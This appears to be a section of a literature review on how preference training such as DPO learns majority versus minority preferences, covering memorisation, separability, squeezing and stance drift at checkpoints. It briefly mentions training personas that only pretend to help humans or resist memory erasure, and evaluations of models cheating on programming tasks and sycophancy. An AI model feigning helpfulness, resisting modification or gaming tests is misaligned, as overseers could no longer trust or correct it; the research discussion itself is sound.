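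### Neighbouring checkpoints can differ by chance

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* that a group's accuracy at a checkpoint may mostly reflect which examples the model saw last. The comparisons above all assume that it is informative about that stage of training. They trained small networks on US survey data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. Overall performance settled before epoch 100, but the gap in error rates between men and women kept changing sharply from one epoch to the next until training ended at epoch 300.

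The order of the data caused most of this variation. In 50 runs with the same order but different starting weights, the gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. In 50 runs with the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest group. The share whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice that of any other group.

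The group gap varied about as much across the later epochs of one run as it did at the end of 200 separate runs. A developer who picks a late checkpoint by overall performance is therefore picking the group gap roughly at random. Ganesh and colleagues could also shift accuracy between groups by reordering the same examples in a single final epoch. The swings are probably smaller in runs that lower the learning rate towards zero. Still, a change in a minority's accuracy between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a trend unless it also appears in neighbouring checkpoints or in runs with other data orders.

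### A sincere minority can look like label noise

Developers also stop training early to keep a network from learning wrong labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image datasets with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

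Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true label even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to the wrong labels in the dataset.

A linear classifier trained on partly wrong labels provably learns in two stages. Its updates at first follow the correct labels, which outnumber the wrong ones. As the classifier fits the correct labels, the wrong ones gain influence, just as a minority's comparisons do in preference training. With enough dimensions, the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label.

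This argument holds even when the outnumbered labels aren't errors. Suppose that on every question 10% of annotators sincerely prefer a list of options to a firm recommendation, and nothing in the prompt shows who they are. The dataset looks just like one in which everyone prefers a firm recommendation and 10% of the labels are random errors, so no stopping rule can discard the errors and keep the sincere preferences. A clue in the prompt would give the sincere labels a pattern that random errors lack, though the network might not learn it before training stops.

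Methods designed for noisy labels could make group gaps worse. Liu and colleagues review some that discard examples with a high loss early in training or replace their labels with the network's own predictions. Their own method adds a term to the loss that pulls the network towards its earlier predictions, which would help preserve the majority's answer. Just Train Twice, a method for helping small groups, instead gives more weight to the examples the network gets wrong early in training.

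*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains why mislabelled examples are hard to tell apart from useful rare ones. Training on either kind can have a large effect on the model's prediction for that same example, but a useful one also helps the model get at least one test example right. A test set with no one from the minority would therefore make the minority's labels look worthless.

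### Why rare cases may need memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model has to memorise some odd-looking examples to be accurate. He defines how far a training method memorises example $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where "correct" means matching the label in the dataset. The difference is large when the rest of the data gives little help with that example.

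Suppose the data contains many small subpopulations, and some of them supply only one training example each. Such an example might be a freak case that will never recur, or it might come from a subpopulation that makes up about one in $n$ cases, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. In the second case, memorising the example would help with the whole subpopulation. One example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. If there are many subpopulations of the second kind, the most accurate method memorises both kinds of example.

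Feldman calculates how much error increases without memorisation for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is around 15%, and a method that doesn't fit these single examples has a rate about 7 points higher. The extra errors are mainly on rare subpopulations, so anything that limits memorisation, including early stopping, can harm them disproportionately.

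Feldman's argument has an exception that is important for preferences. When a common kind of example has an unusual label, the model can infer the usual label from the many similar examples, and memorising the unusual one can make it less accurate. The argument therefore supports longer training to serve people who ask rare kinds of questions, but not people who give minority answers to common questions.

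It is also uncertain how widely the result applies. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory's assumptions fit typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

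### Separate runs learn the same examples late

On ordinary image datasets, the order in which a model learns examples is largely the same from run to run. If it were mostly luck, different runs would leave out different people. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with different starting weights and batches. At each epoch, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong on most images.

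Each image's score was the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over all epochs, so images learned early scored high. Scores from two separate sets of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. The stronger network first learned the images that the weaker one could learn, then went on to others. The pattern also held in a text task, labeling programming questions by language.

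These results are about individual examples, not groups. But if a network learns most of a group's examples late, retraining with a new random seed is unlikely to help that group, and developers who use similar networks and stop at similar accuracy may all underserve the same people. This doesn't conflict with the swings that Ganesh and colleagues found, which concern borderline predictions after overall performance has settled.

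The order also depends on the model, however. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 images in a different order from neural networks, with a correlation of only 0.35. Bell and Sagun likewise found that the ranking of class pairs by difficulty varied between models, especially between simple models and large pretrained ones. A preference that one pretrained model learns late might therefore come earlier in another.

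The shared order also disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the networks could only memorise. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), another survey, likewise says that networks learn clean examples in a consistent order but memorise others by varied paths. If nothing in a minority's comparisons indicates who made them, which ones a long run memorises first will probably vary between runs.

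## Which preferences language models learn first

Image models tend to learn the same images late across separate training runs, and language models show a similar pattern when they learn preferences. Im and Li's study comes closest to explaining this pattern, by linking learning speed to separability. Their experiments don't involve groups of people, so applying the result to a majority and a minority takes extra steps.

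### Training a model to answer in character

Im and Li used a set of personas that the AI company Anthropic built for testing language models. The personas cover personality traits, religions, moral views and attitudes such as not wanting one's memory erased. Each has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. Im and Li asked Llama-2-7B whether each statement was something it would say, and used DPO to train it to answer "Yes" to those that fit the persona and "No" to the others.

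The researchers first trained only the last layer, which turns the model's final internal representation into a probability for each possible next word. Among the five personas they compared, the loss fell fastest for "subscribes to Buddhism", where statements that fit the persona were furthest from those that didn't, and slowest for "subscribes to average utilitarianism", where the two groups were closest together.

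Their main theorem limits how far the last layer's weights $W$ can move. If $s$ is the distance between the average representations of the two sets of statements, then after $t$ steps, with high probability,

$$\|W(t) - W(0)\| \le 6\,\beta\,\eta\,t\,s$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's KL weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Doubling the separation doubles the limit. Since this is an upper bound, it shows only that the weights can't move quickly for a poorly separated persona, not that they must move quickly for a well separated one. A second theorem partly fills the gap. If the statements cluster tightly enough around their averages, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards a near-optimal direction at a rate at least proportional to $s$. In the experiments, the weight change did grow steadily with the number of steps, and faster for the better separated personas.

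### Two behaviours in one training run

When a model starts training on several behaviours at once, it is still identical to its reference, so every example has the same influence on the first update. That update moves the weights for "Yes" towards the representation of each fitting statement and away from that of each non-fitting one. Behaviour $i$ therefore contributes $b_i$, the difference between the average representations of its fitting and non-fitting statements. The length of $b_i$ is the behaviour's separability.

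With $m$ behaviours of equal size, the first update therefore points along the mean $\bar b$ of all the $b_i$. It improves behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. Im and Li rescale this into a priority level,

$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the $b_i$.

Take two behaviours with separations of 4 and 1 in unrelated (orthogonal) directions. Then $\bar b = (2,\ 0.5)$, with a length of about 2.06, and the priority levels are

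$$P_1 = \frac{2 \times 4}{2.06 \times 4} \approx 0.97, \qquad P_2 = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{2.06 \times 4} \approx 0.06$$

A fourfold difference in separation becomes a sixteenfold difference in priority because separation is squared, as feature strength was in the linear model. Direction also matters. If the two behaviours pointed the same way, the weaker one would gain five times as much from the first step (2.5 instead of 0.5), because training on the stronger one's examples would also strengthen it.

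The formula covers one training step, but the ordering lasted much longer. Im and Li trained Llama on two pairs of personas. One pair had a large priority gap (a persona that only pretends to want to help humans, and "risk seeking"), and the higher-priority persona's loss fell much faster. The other pair had a small gap ("desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam"), and the two loss curves were closer.

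The same held when they trained all of the model's weights for one epoch with AdamW, a variant of Adam. When they repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B with different pairs, the losses again diverged when the gap was large and stayed very close for most of training when it was small. Test loss on the five single personas also followed the order of separability, so the effect isn't just faster memorisation.

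This is good evidence that separability affects learning speed, but the setting is narrow. The model only had to classify statements with a one-word answer. Each persona had the same number of examples, all consistently labelled, and no persona stood for a group of people. The sample was small, with two pairs of personas per model, and the personas in a pair differ in more than their priority. Im and Li suggest that DPO could favour some political views or beliefs over others in this way, but they didn't test this on people's preferences.

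They also found that learning a persona pushes its two sets of statements further apart, which makes the persona easier to reverse. When they flipped the labels and trained again, the loss fell faster for the already trained model than for the original. On Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, about 100 steps on flipped labels undid most of the earlier training. So a preference learned early may not last if later batches train the model toward the opposite one.

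### Extending the formula to a majority and a minority

Im and Li gave every behaviour equal weight. The natural extension to unequal groups, which they didn't derive or test, weights each $b_i$ by the group's share $w_i$ of the data:

$$\bar b = \sum_i w_i\, b_i$$

Suppose the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the two groups want exactly opposite things, so that $b_2 = -b_1$. The first update is then $0.8\,b_1 - 0.2\,b_1 = 0.6\,b_1$. It points directly away from the minority's preference, and that preference has a priority level of −1.

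Real preferences are rarely exact opposites. The table shows how much each group gains from the first update, for the same shares and equal separations. A gain of 1 is what a group would get if everyone agreed.

| Angle between the two preferences | Majority's gain | Minority's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 90° (unrelated) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 104.5° | 0.75 | 0 |
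| 120° | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 180° (opposite) | 0.60 | −0.60 |

The model's fit to the minority's preferences gets worse once the angle passes about 104.5°, the same condition on conflicting gradients that Francazi and colleagues found for classifiers. At 120° the decline may be temporary, because the majority's examples lose influence as the model fits them. At 180° it is permanent if the two groups judge the same statements and nothing identifies who is judging. Greater separability can't prevent this either, because flipping the labels on the same statements leaves the separation unchanged.

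Disagreement within a group also slows learning. If 30% of a group's labels go against the rest, its $b_i$ shrinks to 0.4 of its full length (0.7 − 0.3). In the 90° case, a majority split 70/30 would gain $0.8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.13$ from the first update, less than the 0.20 gained by a unanimous minority a quarter of its size. A model could therefore learn the preferences of a small group that agrees faster than those of a larger, divided group, at least at first.

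### Some comparisons come late in every run

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied ordinary chatbot answers instead of yes/no questions. They defined a comparison's *learned step* as the step after which DPO's margin between the two answers stays above 0.4, which corresponds to about 60% confidence in the right choice. They measured it on held-out comparisons so that it wouldn't depend on when the model saw an example.

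The study tracked when models learned each of 300 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. It covered 40 runs, with four models of 2 to 9 billion weights each trained on ten different samples of data. Models learned the comparisons at steps ranging from 1 to 948, and the order was much the same across runs. This matches what Hacohen and colleagues found for images, and here the order also held when the training sample changed.

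Measuring learned steps requires checking the model constantly during training, so Gao and colleagues also used a measure that takes less compute, which is the loss on each comparison after training on the other half of the data. Its correlation with the average learned step was about 0.93. When they trained models for one epoch, removing the 40% or 50% of comparisons with the highest loss improved the models' answers, as judged by another reward model. Sorting the remaining comparisons from easy to hard made little further difference.

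How much of the data was too difficult depended on the model. Among Qwen-2.5 models, the one with 3 billion weights did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and the one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard comparisons exceed a smaller model's capacity.

The comparisons that models learn late could be minority preferences, but direct opposition to the majority probably isn't the main source of difficulty. If most of these comparisons reversed what the majority wanted, flipping their labels should have helped. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in one dataset, and the drop in performance remained. Subtle or unusual preferences could still be the main source. UltraFeedback can't be used to settle this, because its judgements come from an AI model and not from people in identifiable groups.

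The recommended recipe, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier comparisons. On UltraFeedback, it kept half the data and raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1%. Developers have good reason to want that gain, but if a minority's preferences are in the harder half, the recipe removes them from training, and a judge with mainstream tastes could score their removal as an improvement.

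### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

A model can learn to rank two answers correctly while becoming less likely to give either. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain how by following one update at a time. After a step on prompt $x_u$, the change in the model's log-probabilities for prompt $x_o$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

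$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target. $\mathcal{K}$ is again the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the model treats the two examples. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1.

Researchers fine-tuned six small models from the Pythia and Qwen families on 5,000 examples and checked 500 prompts every 25 updates. During supervised fine-tuning, the example answers became steadily more likely. Rephrasings of those answers became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. So did the rejected answers, even though the models never trained on them at this stage. Early updates raise the probability of similar answers along with that of the example. As the model fits the example, this effect weakens, and the example's rising probability takes probability away from all other answers.

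In the running example, suppose all the example answers are firm recommendations. An early checkpoint might then be a little more likely to list options than either the original model or a later checkpoint. But the early rise was small, and it was in the probability of particular texts, not in how often a model gives a type of answer.

The model also kept becoming more likely to answer a question with the preferred answer to a different question in the training set. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for some hallucinations. The same mechanism could lead a model to use a majority's style of answer on prompts that mostly a minority asks.

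DPO behaves differently because it also lowers the probability of rejected answers. When Ren and Sutherland trained on a fixed set of answers for eight epochs, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely, although the gap between them kept widening. The probability moved to outputs that were already the most likely under the model. The average log-probability of the model's top word-by-word choices rose from −113 to −63.

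In the *squeezing effect*, training a model against an unlikely answer can also make other answers less likely, while the most likely answer gains. Suppose a model gives a firm recommendation 70% of the time, a list of options 20% and a bare referral 10%, and one large update pushes down the referral. The scores of the other two answers rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the three scores change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The new probabilities are 83%, 14% and 2%. The list of options becomes less likely, although the update was only meant to push down the referral, because the firm recommendation's score rises more.

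If the model rarely gives a minority's answer to begin with, training on unrelated comparisons could therefore make that answer even less likely. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO worsens the general fall in probability. Training on answers the model has just generated should reduce the squeezing, because the rejected answers are then more probable. Most developers also run DPO for far fewer than eight epochs.

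Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a condition for when the preferred answer falls. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, and $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between them. Under DPO, the preferred answer becomes less likely when

$$\rho > \frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|}$$

In other words, the two answers must look similar to the model, and the rejected one must have the larger gradient. The similarity and the gradients both change during training, so a run can lower the probability of both answers at first and only later start to preserve that of the preferred one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing to errors that grow quickly along high-curvature directions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*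 (2025) extends the step-by-step analysis to GRPO, where the training answers themselves change at every iteration.

These results complicate the idea of a learning time. Gao and colleagues define a model as having learned a minority's comparison once the margin is large enough. But users see the answers the model generates, and by then the model may give the minority's preferred answer less often than it did before training.

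### Whether learned features match their share of the data

Whether a model learns a feature depends on how consistently the feature differs between preferred and rejected answers, even if the developer didn't intend the difference. In Im and Li's formula, a feature that is equally common in both cancels out of $b_i$, however often it appears in the preferred answers.

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) shows that models absorb incidental differences that consistently separate preferred answers from rejected ones. It paired answers from two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and in one dataset always labelled Gemma's answer as the better one. Gemma's answers had more emojis, among other stylistic differences, and models trained on this dataset picked up the style. When a reward model chose the better answer from the same pairs, about 70% of the winners came from Gemma, and training on those labels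 gave better results. A small Llama-3.2 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2% before training, 20.0% after training on the reward model's labels, and 10.3% after training on the fixed ones. The experiment doesn't show that a feature present in 70% of winners appears in 70% of the trained model's answers.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tested something closer to this with opinions. They took global survey questions, along with the distributions of answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and had GPT-3.5 write a response expressing each opinion. In the training data, each opinion was preferred as often as people in that country held it, and the rejected opinion was a random alternative. They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

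Supervised fine-tuning brought the models' opinions fairly close to the survey results, and DPO undid much of this. For Pythia, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey distribution (zero is a perfect match) was 0.12 to 0.14 after supervised fine-tuning, depending on the country, and 0.33 to 0.39 after DPO. The distance rose rapidly early in DPO training. Meanwhile, the reward margins for the most common opinions increased, but those for the least common opinions stayed negative and kept falling.

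The training objective by itself predicts this outcome. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who hold opinion $i$, and suppose the rejected opinion comes evenly from the alternatives. Whenever opinions $i$ and $j$ meet, $i$ wins a fraction $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of the time, so the Bradley-Terry reward of each opinion is $\ln p_i$. The policy that DPO aims for is then

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\; p_i^{\,1/\beta} \;\approx\; p_i^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

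because supervised fine-tuning has already made the reference model's probabilities roughly equal to $p_i$. DPO in effect counts the survey twice or more. On one question about the European Union's climate policy, 56% of people chose "somewhat good job" and 8% chose "very bad job". Even with $\beta = 1$, the formula turns these shares into about 81% and 2%, and the smaller values that developers normally use are more extreme. The margin for the 8% opinion over the 56% one heads towards $\ln(0.08/0.56) \approx -1.9$, so more training can't make it positive.

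The minority opinions in this experiment were therefore not late. The objective suppressed them, and the best match to the population came before DPO began. (Yao and colleagues also propose a training method that targets the whole distribution.)

Models trained on real annotators' preferences show a similar gap at the end of training. *MixDPO* (2026) reports preference margins by education level for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO on PRISM and on a second dataset, Community Alignment. In both datasets, education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have lower margins than average, which was not visible in the average over all comparisons. These results can't show whether the gap comes from late learning or from averaging, because they come from a finished model and the groups may differ in how hard their preferences are to learn.

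### The spectrum of a weight update is something else

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for an order of learning in the weights. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small additive change to each weight matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to split each change into a sum of simple parts, ranked by size. They call the 16 largest parts the head and the remaining parts (up to 48) the tail.

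Across 12 combinations of model, method and data, a few parts grew to stand out from the others, while many smaller ones remained. In the most closely tracked run, these prominent parts emerged early, but overall concentration increased only slightly. The effective number of contributing parts fell from 43.6 at step 31 to 41.5 at step 93, then ended at 42.0.

Adding only the head component to the original model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the tail component did almost nothing. But when Zhang and colleagues restricted training to the head, the model performed much worse than it did with full training, especially on unfamiliar tasks. They suggest that widely shared preferences accumulate in the head, while conditional or rare ones stay scattered in the tail.

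That would be consistent with a model learning majority preferences first, but they didn't test this. They compared the head and tail on tasks that had checkable answers and didn't involve groups of people. A direct test would load only the head and measure whether accuracy falls more on a minority's comparisons than on a majority's.

This spectrum isn't evidence of spectral bias, despite the name. Spectral bias concerns how rapidly a model's output varies as its input changes, while singular values measure how strongly a change to the weights acts in each direction. A large singular value therefore doesn't imply a smooth change in output. If a pretrained model already has a feature for a narrow kind of medical question, one large part of the update could add a sharp exception for those questions alone. A smooth, general shift in tone could also be spread over many small parts.

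### The missing experiment

The most direct test would mix comparisons from two real groups in several proportions, then score every checkpoint separately on each group's held-out comparisons. A literature search turned up no experiment that does all of this. Several come close:

| Study | Groups | Shares | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and Li | Personas, no people | Equal | During training, by persona |
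| Gao and colleagues | None | Not applicable | During training, by comparison |
| Yao and colleagues | Real survey opinions, synthetic answers | Fixed by the survey | During training, by opinion |
| *MixDPO* | Annotators by education | Fixed by the dataset | After training |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Survey answers from pairs of groups | 0% to 100% | After training |

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected data that could support such a test. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The paired models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness, so models do learn somewhat different behaviour from different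 groups' ratings. But the study didn't train models on mixtures in which each group's share of the ratings varied.

Creating an artificial minority is easier but less informative. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) flipped random labels in an image generator's training data and found that the generator's performance declined as the share of flipped labels grew. Random flips have no pattern for a model to learn late in training, so the experiment measures how much they harm learning of the majority's preferences and can't show whether a minority's preferences catch up. The paper notes that real minority preferences are distributed differently. Bhatia and colleagues scored successive checkpoints of language models by stance rather than by annotator group.

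A good version of the experiment would have to separate the effect of the minority's share of the data from the effect of its number of comparisons. If the dataset always has 10,000 comparisons, cutting the minority's share from 50% to 5% also cuts its comparisons from 5,000 to 500. A second set of runs could hold the minority at 500 comparisons and vary only the size of the majority. Each mixture would also need runs with several data orders, since the gap between groups in a single run can vary by chance, and training would have to continue well past the usual stopping point.

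The most informative variation would be to run every mixture twice, once with the annotator's group stated in the prompt and once without. If the model is just slower to learn minority preferences, its held-out accuracy on them should keep rising in the labelled runs after its accuracy on majority preferences has levelled off. In the unlabelled runs, minority accuracy should fall below 50% early and stay there on questions where the groups disagree and the prompt gives no clue about who is judging.

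## Values measured at successive checkpoints

No experiment has tracked two real groups' preferences through a whole training run, but researchers have tracked the opinions a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues measured these at checkpoints throughout supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Their models' stances shifted mostly early, and the content of the training examples mattered more than the length of the run. Work on a different trait, emergent misalignment, shows that some behaviour can fail to appear until a model has nearly finished learning its main task.

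### Stances shift early in supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues started from pretrained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They took their 550 test questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics on which people plainly disagree. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's stance labels and agreed with 92%. On 25,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-4o's about 93% of the time.

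Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability over a training phase. Drift time is how long the probability takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest level. With only 50 questions per topic, that interval could easily extend 0.1 on each side, so the probability may still be noticeably short of that level when the stance is counted as having arrived.

Each model trained for three epochs on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat's English training set has about 256,000 conversations, with answers from GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 47,000 synthetic instructions and answers, mostly for practical tasks. The probability that Llama-3-3B gave a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 with training on WildChat but only 0.01 with Alpaca. With Alpaca, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15 instead.

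These shifts match the training data. Among the examples closest to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Both get a neutral stance score, even though a balanced discussion presents the minority's view along with the majority's and a refusal presents neither.

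The drift time of 0.09 for the neutral shift is imprecise because the WildChat run, which lasted about 6,000 steps, had a checkpoint only every 500. The shift was nearly complete at the first checkpoint, about 9% of the way through, so it could have taken 50 steps or 450. With batches of 128, the model had trained on 64,000 conversations by step 500, more than the whole Alpaca training set contains. A change early in a long run can therefore take more examples than many fine-tuning runs use.

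The content of the data explains WildChat's larger shift much better than the length of training does. The WildChat run was more than five times as long as the Alpaca run, but the neutral stance had nearly peaked by step 500 of the WildChat run. The Alpaca run continued to about step 1,100 without any similar rise.

### Preference pairs that agree about values

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared three methods. One was DPO, and another was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model. The third, SimPO, resembles DPO but has no reference model:

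$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ gives an average log-probability per token, so long answers aren't penalised for their length. The preferred answer has to score higher than the rejected one by a target margin, $\gamma$.

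They describe the resulting drift as minimal. This is fair for DPO on UltraFeedback, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate, but less so for the other methods. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

Still, most of the shifts were small, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed only in style or tone. A feature that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers cancels out of the first DPO update, however separable it is. The annotators' own values hardly matter in that case. A minority could supply half of the comparisons and still have no effect on the model's stances, because its members would have no pairs that let them choose between different stances.

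### When the answers take opposite sides

To test whether the methods themselves resist changes in stance, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset by having a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They always labeled the supporting answer as preferred in one set of runs and reversed the labels in the other.

The table averages their results over the 11 topics for models first trained on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance the labels favoured.

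| Method | Llama-3-3B, towards support | Llama-3-3B, towards opposition | Qwen3-4B, towards support | Qwen3-4B, towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO can clearly change a model's stances after supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it strongly amplifies stances the model already takes and moves it only partway towards those it rarely takes. Their main example is Llama-3-3B on immigration, where the support labels raised support by 0.53 and the opposition labels raised opposition by 0.46. (The main text calls the 0.46 a change in support, but the full results show that support fell by 0.06.)

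The Qwen averages fit that conclusion, but the Llama averages don't. On abortion, the Llama model must have started at least 86% neutral, since neutrality fell by 0.86 under the support labels. DPO then raised support by 0.84 or opposition by 0.90, depending only on the labels.

Given the starting probabilities, we would expect a lopsided result like Qwen's. If training multiplies a stance's odds by ten, a stance that starts at 30% rises to 81% and becomes dominant, while one that starts at 3% rises only to 24%.

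SimPO's results are the most relevant to late learning. All the labels favoured opposition, yet opposition had hardly moved in either model by the end of the run. On immigration, support in the Llama model fell by 0.06, and nearly all of that probability went to neutral answers. This resembles the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from one answer moves to whichever answer was already most likely. If a stance can fail to appear when every comparison favours it, one favoured by a tenth of them would probably do worse over the same number of steps.

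On immigration, support might have risen further in a longer SimPO run, because it was still approaching its peak at the last checkpoint. The full results give a drift time of 1.00, although the main text gives 0.34. DPO was also a little slower with the stance that was usually rarer. In the Llama model, the average drift time was 0.56 towards opposition and 0.44 towards support. The gap is only about one checkpoint, so it is weak evidence of a delay.

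These runs can't show that the choice of method caused the differences. Bhatia and colleagues used commonly recommended settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other methods. They suggest that SimPO's target margin limits its drift, but changing the margin made little difference. SimPO's lower learning rate is at least as good an explanation. They attribute PPO's limited drift to the KL penalty, and in their tests a weaker penalty did allow more drift.

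PPO can also change a model's values. In runs that started from Alpaca instead of WildChat, opposition labels raised opposition by an average of 0.36 under PPO and 0.27 under DPO. The appendix lists the same magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be a mistake.

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ makes DPO drift less because the model stays closer to its reference. This is probably a slip. In the DPO objective, $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the reference, so a smaller $\beta$ should allow more drift. A smaller $\beta$ can slow the first few DPO updates, which are proportional to it, but Adam largely cancels that effect.

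### What a topic score can't show about groups

All of these results concern topics, not groups of people. Each synthetic run was unanimous, so it had no minority whose progress anyone could measure. The score for a topic is also an average, so a model that supports immigration on half the questions and opposes it on the other half gets the same score as one that is evenly split on every question. As Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, the score also doesn't distinguish between economic and cultural grounds for opposition, though these may come from different groups with different values.

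The choice of topics is also biased. PRISM's contributors came from 75 countries, but most were fluent English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. The test can't detect the loss of views on topics they didn't raise, such as indigenous land rights.

The synthetic dataset could support a simple version of the missing experiment if a researcher reversed the labels on a tenth of the pairs.

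### Where Gemini and Olmo pick up their behaviour

In the 2026 post *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how much of a commercial model's behaviour is already present after supervised fine-tuning. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, on Gemini's usual data, and compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through the remaining training stages.

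The two versions scored about the same on tests of choices in ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and cheating on programming tasks. The team also ran automated checks on answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

The team warn against extending the finding to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also note that many of the problems flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms. The comparison doesn't separate pretraining from supervised fine-tuning, and it covers only the end of a stage, so it can't show when a change happened within that stage. None of the tests measured whose opinions the models express.

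Results from other models are mixed. On *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a set of scenarios in which social roles conflict, OLMo 2's focus on security in work-related cases rose from 55% to 82% with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 78% in the final model. That fits the Gemini result. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares each stage of Olmo 3 with the finished model on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, the similarity scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning and from 0.88 to 0.97 after DPO, so much of the change toward the finished model came from DPO. For the Think model of the same size, one of the scores had already reached 0.92 after supervised fine-tuning.

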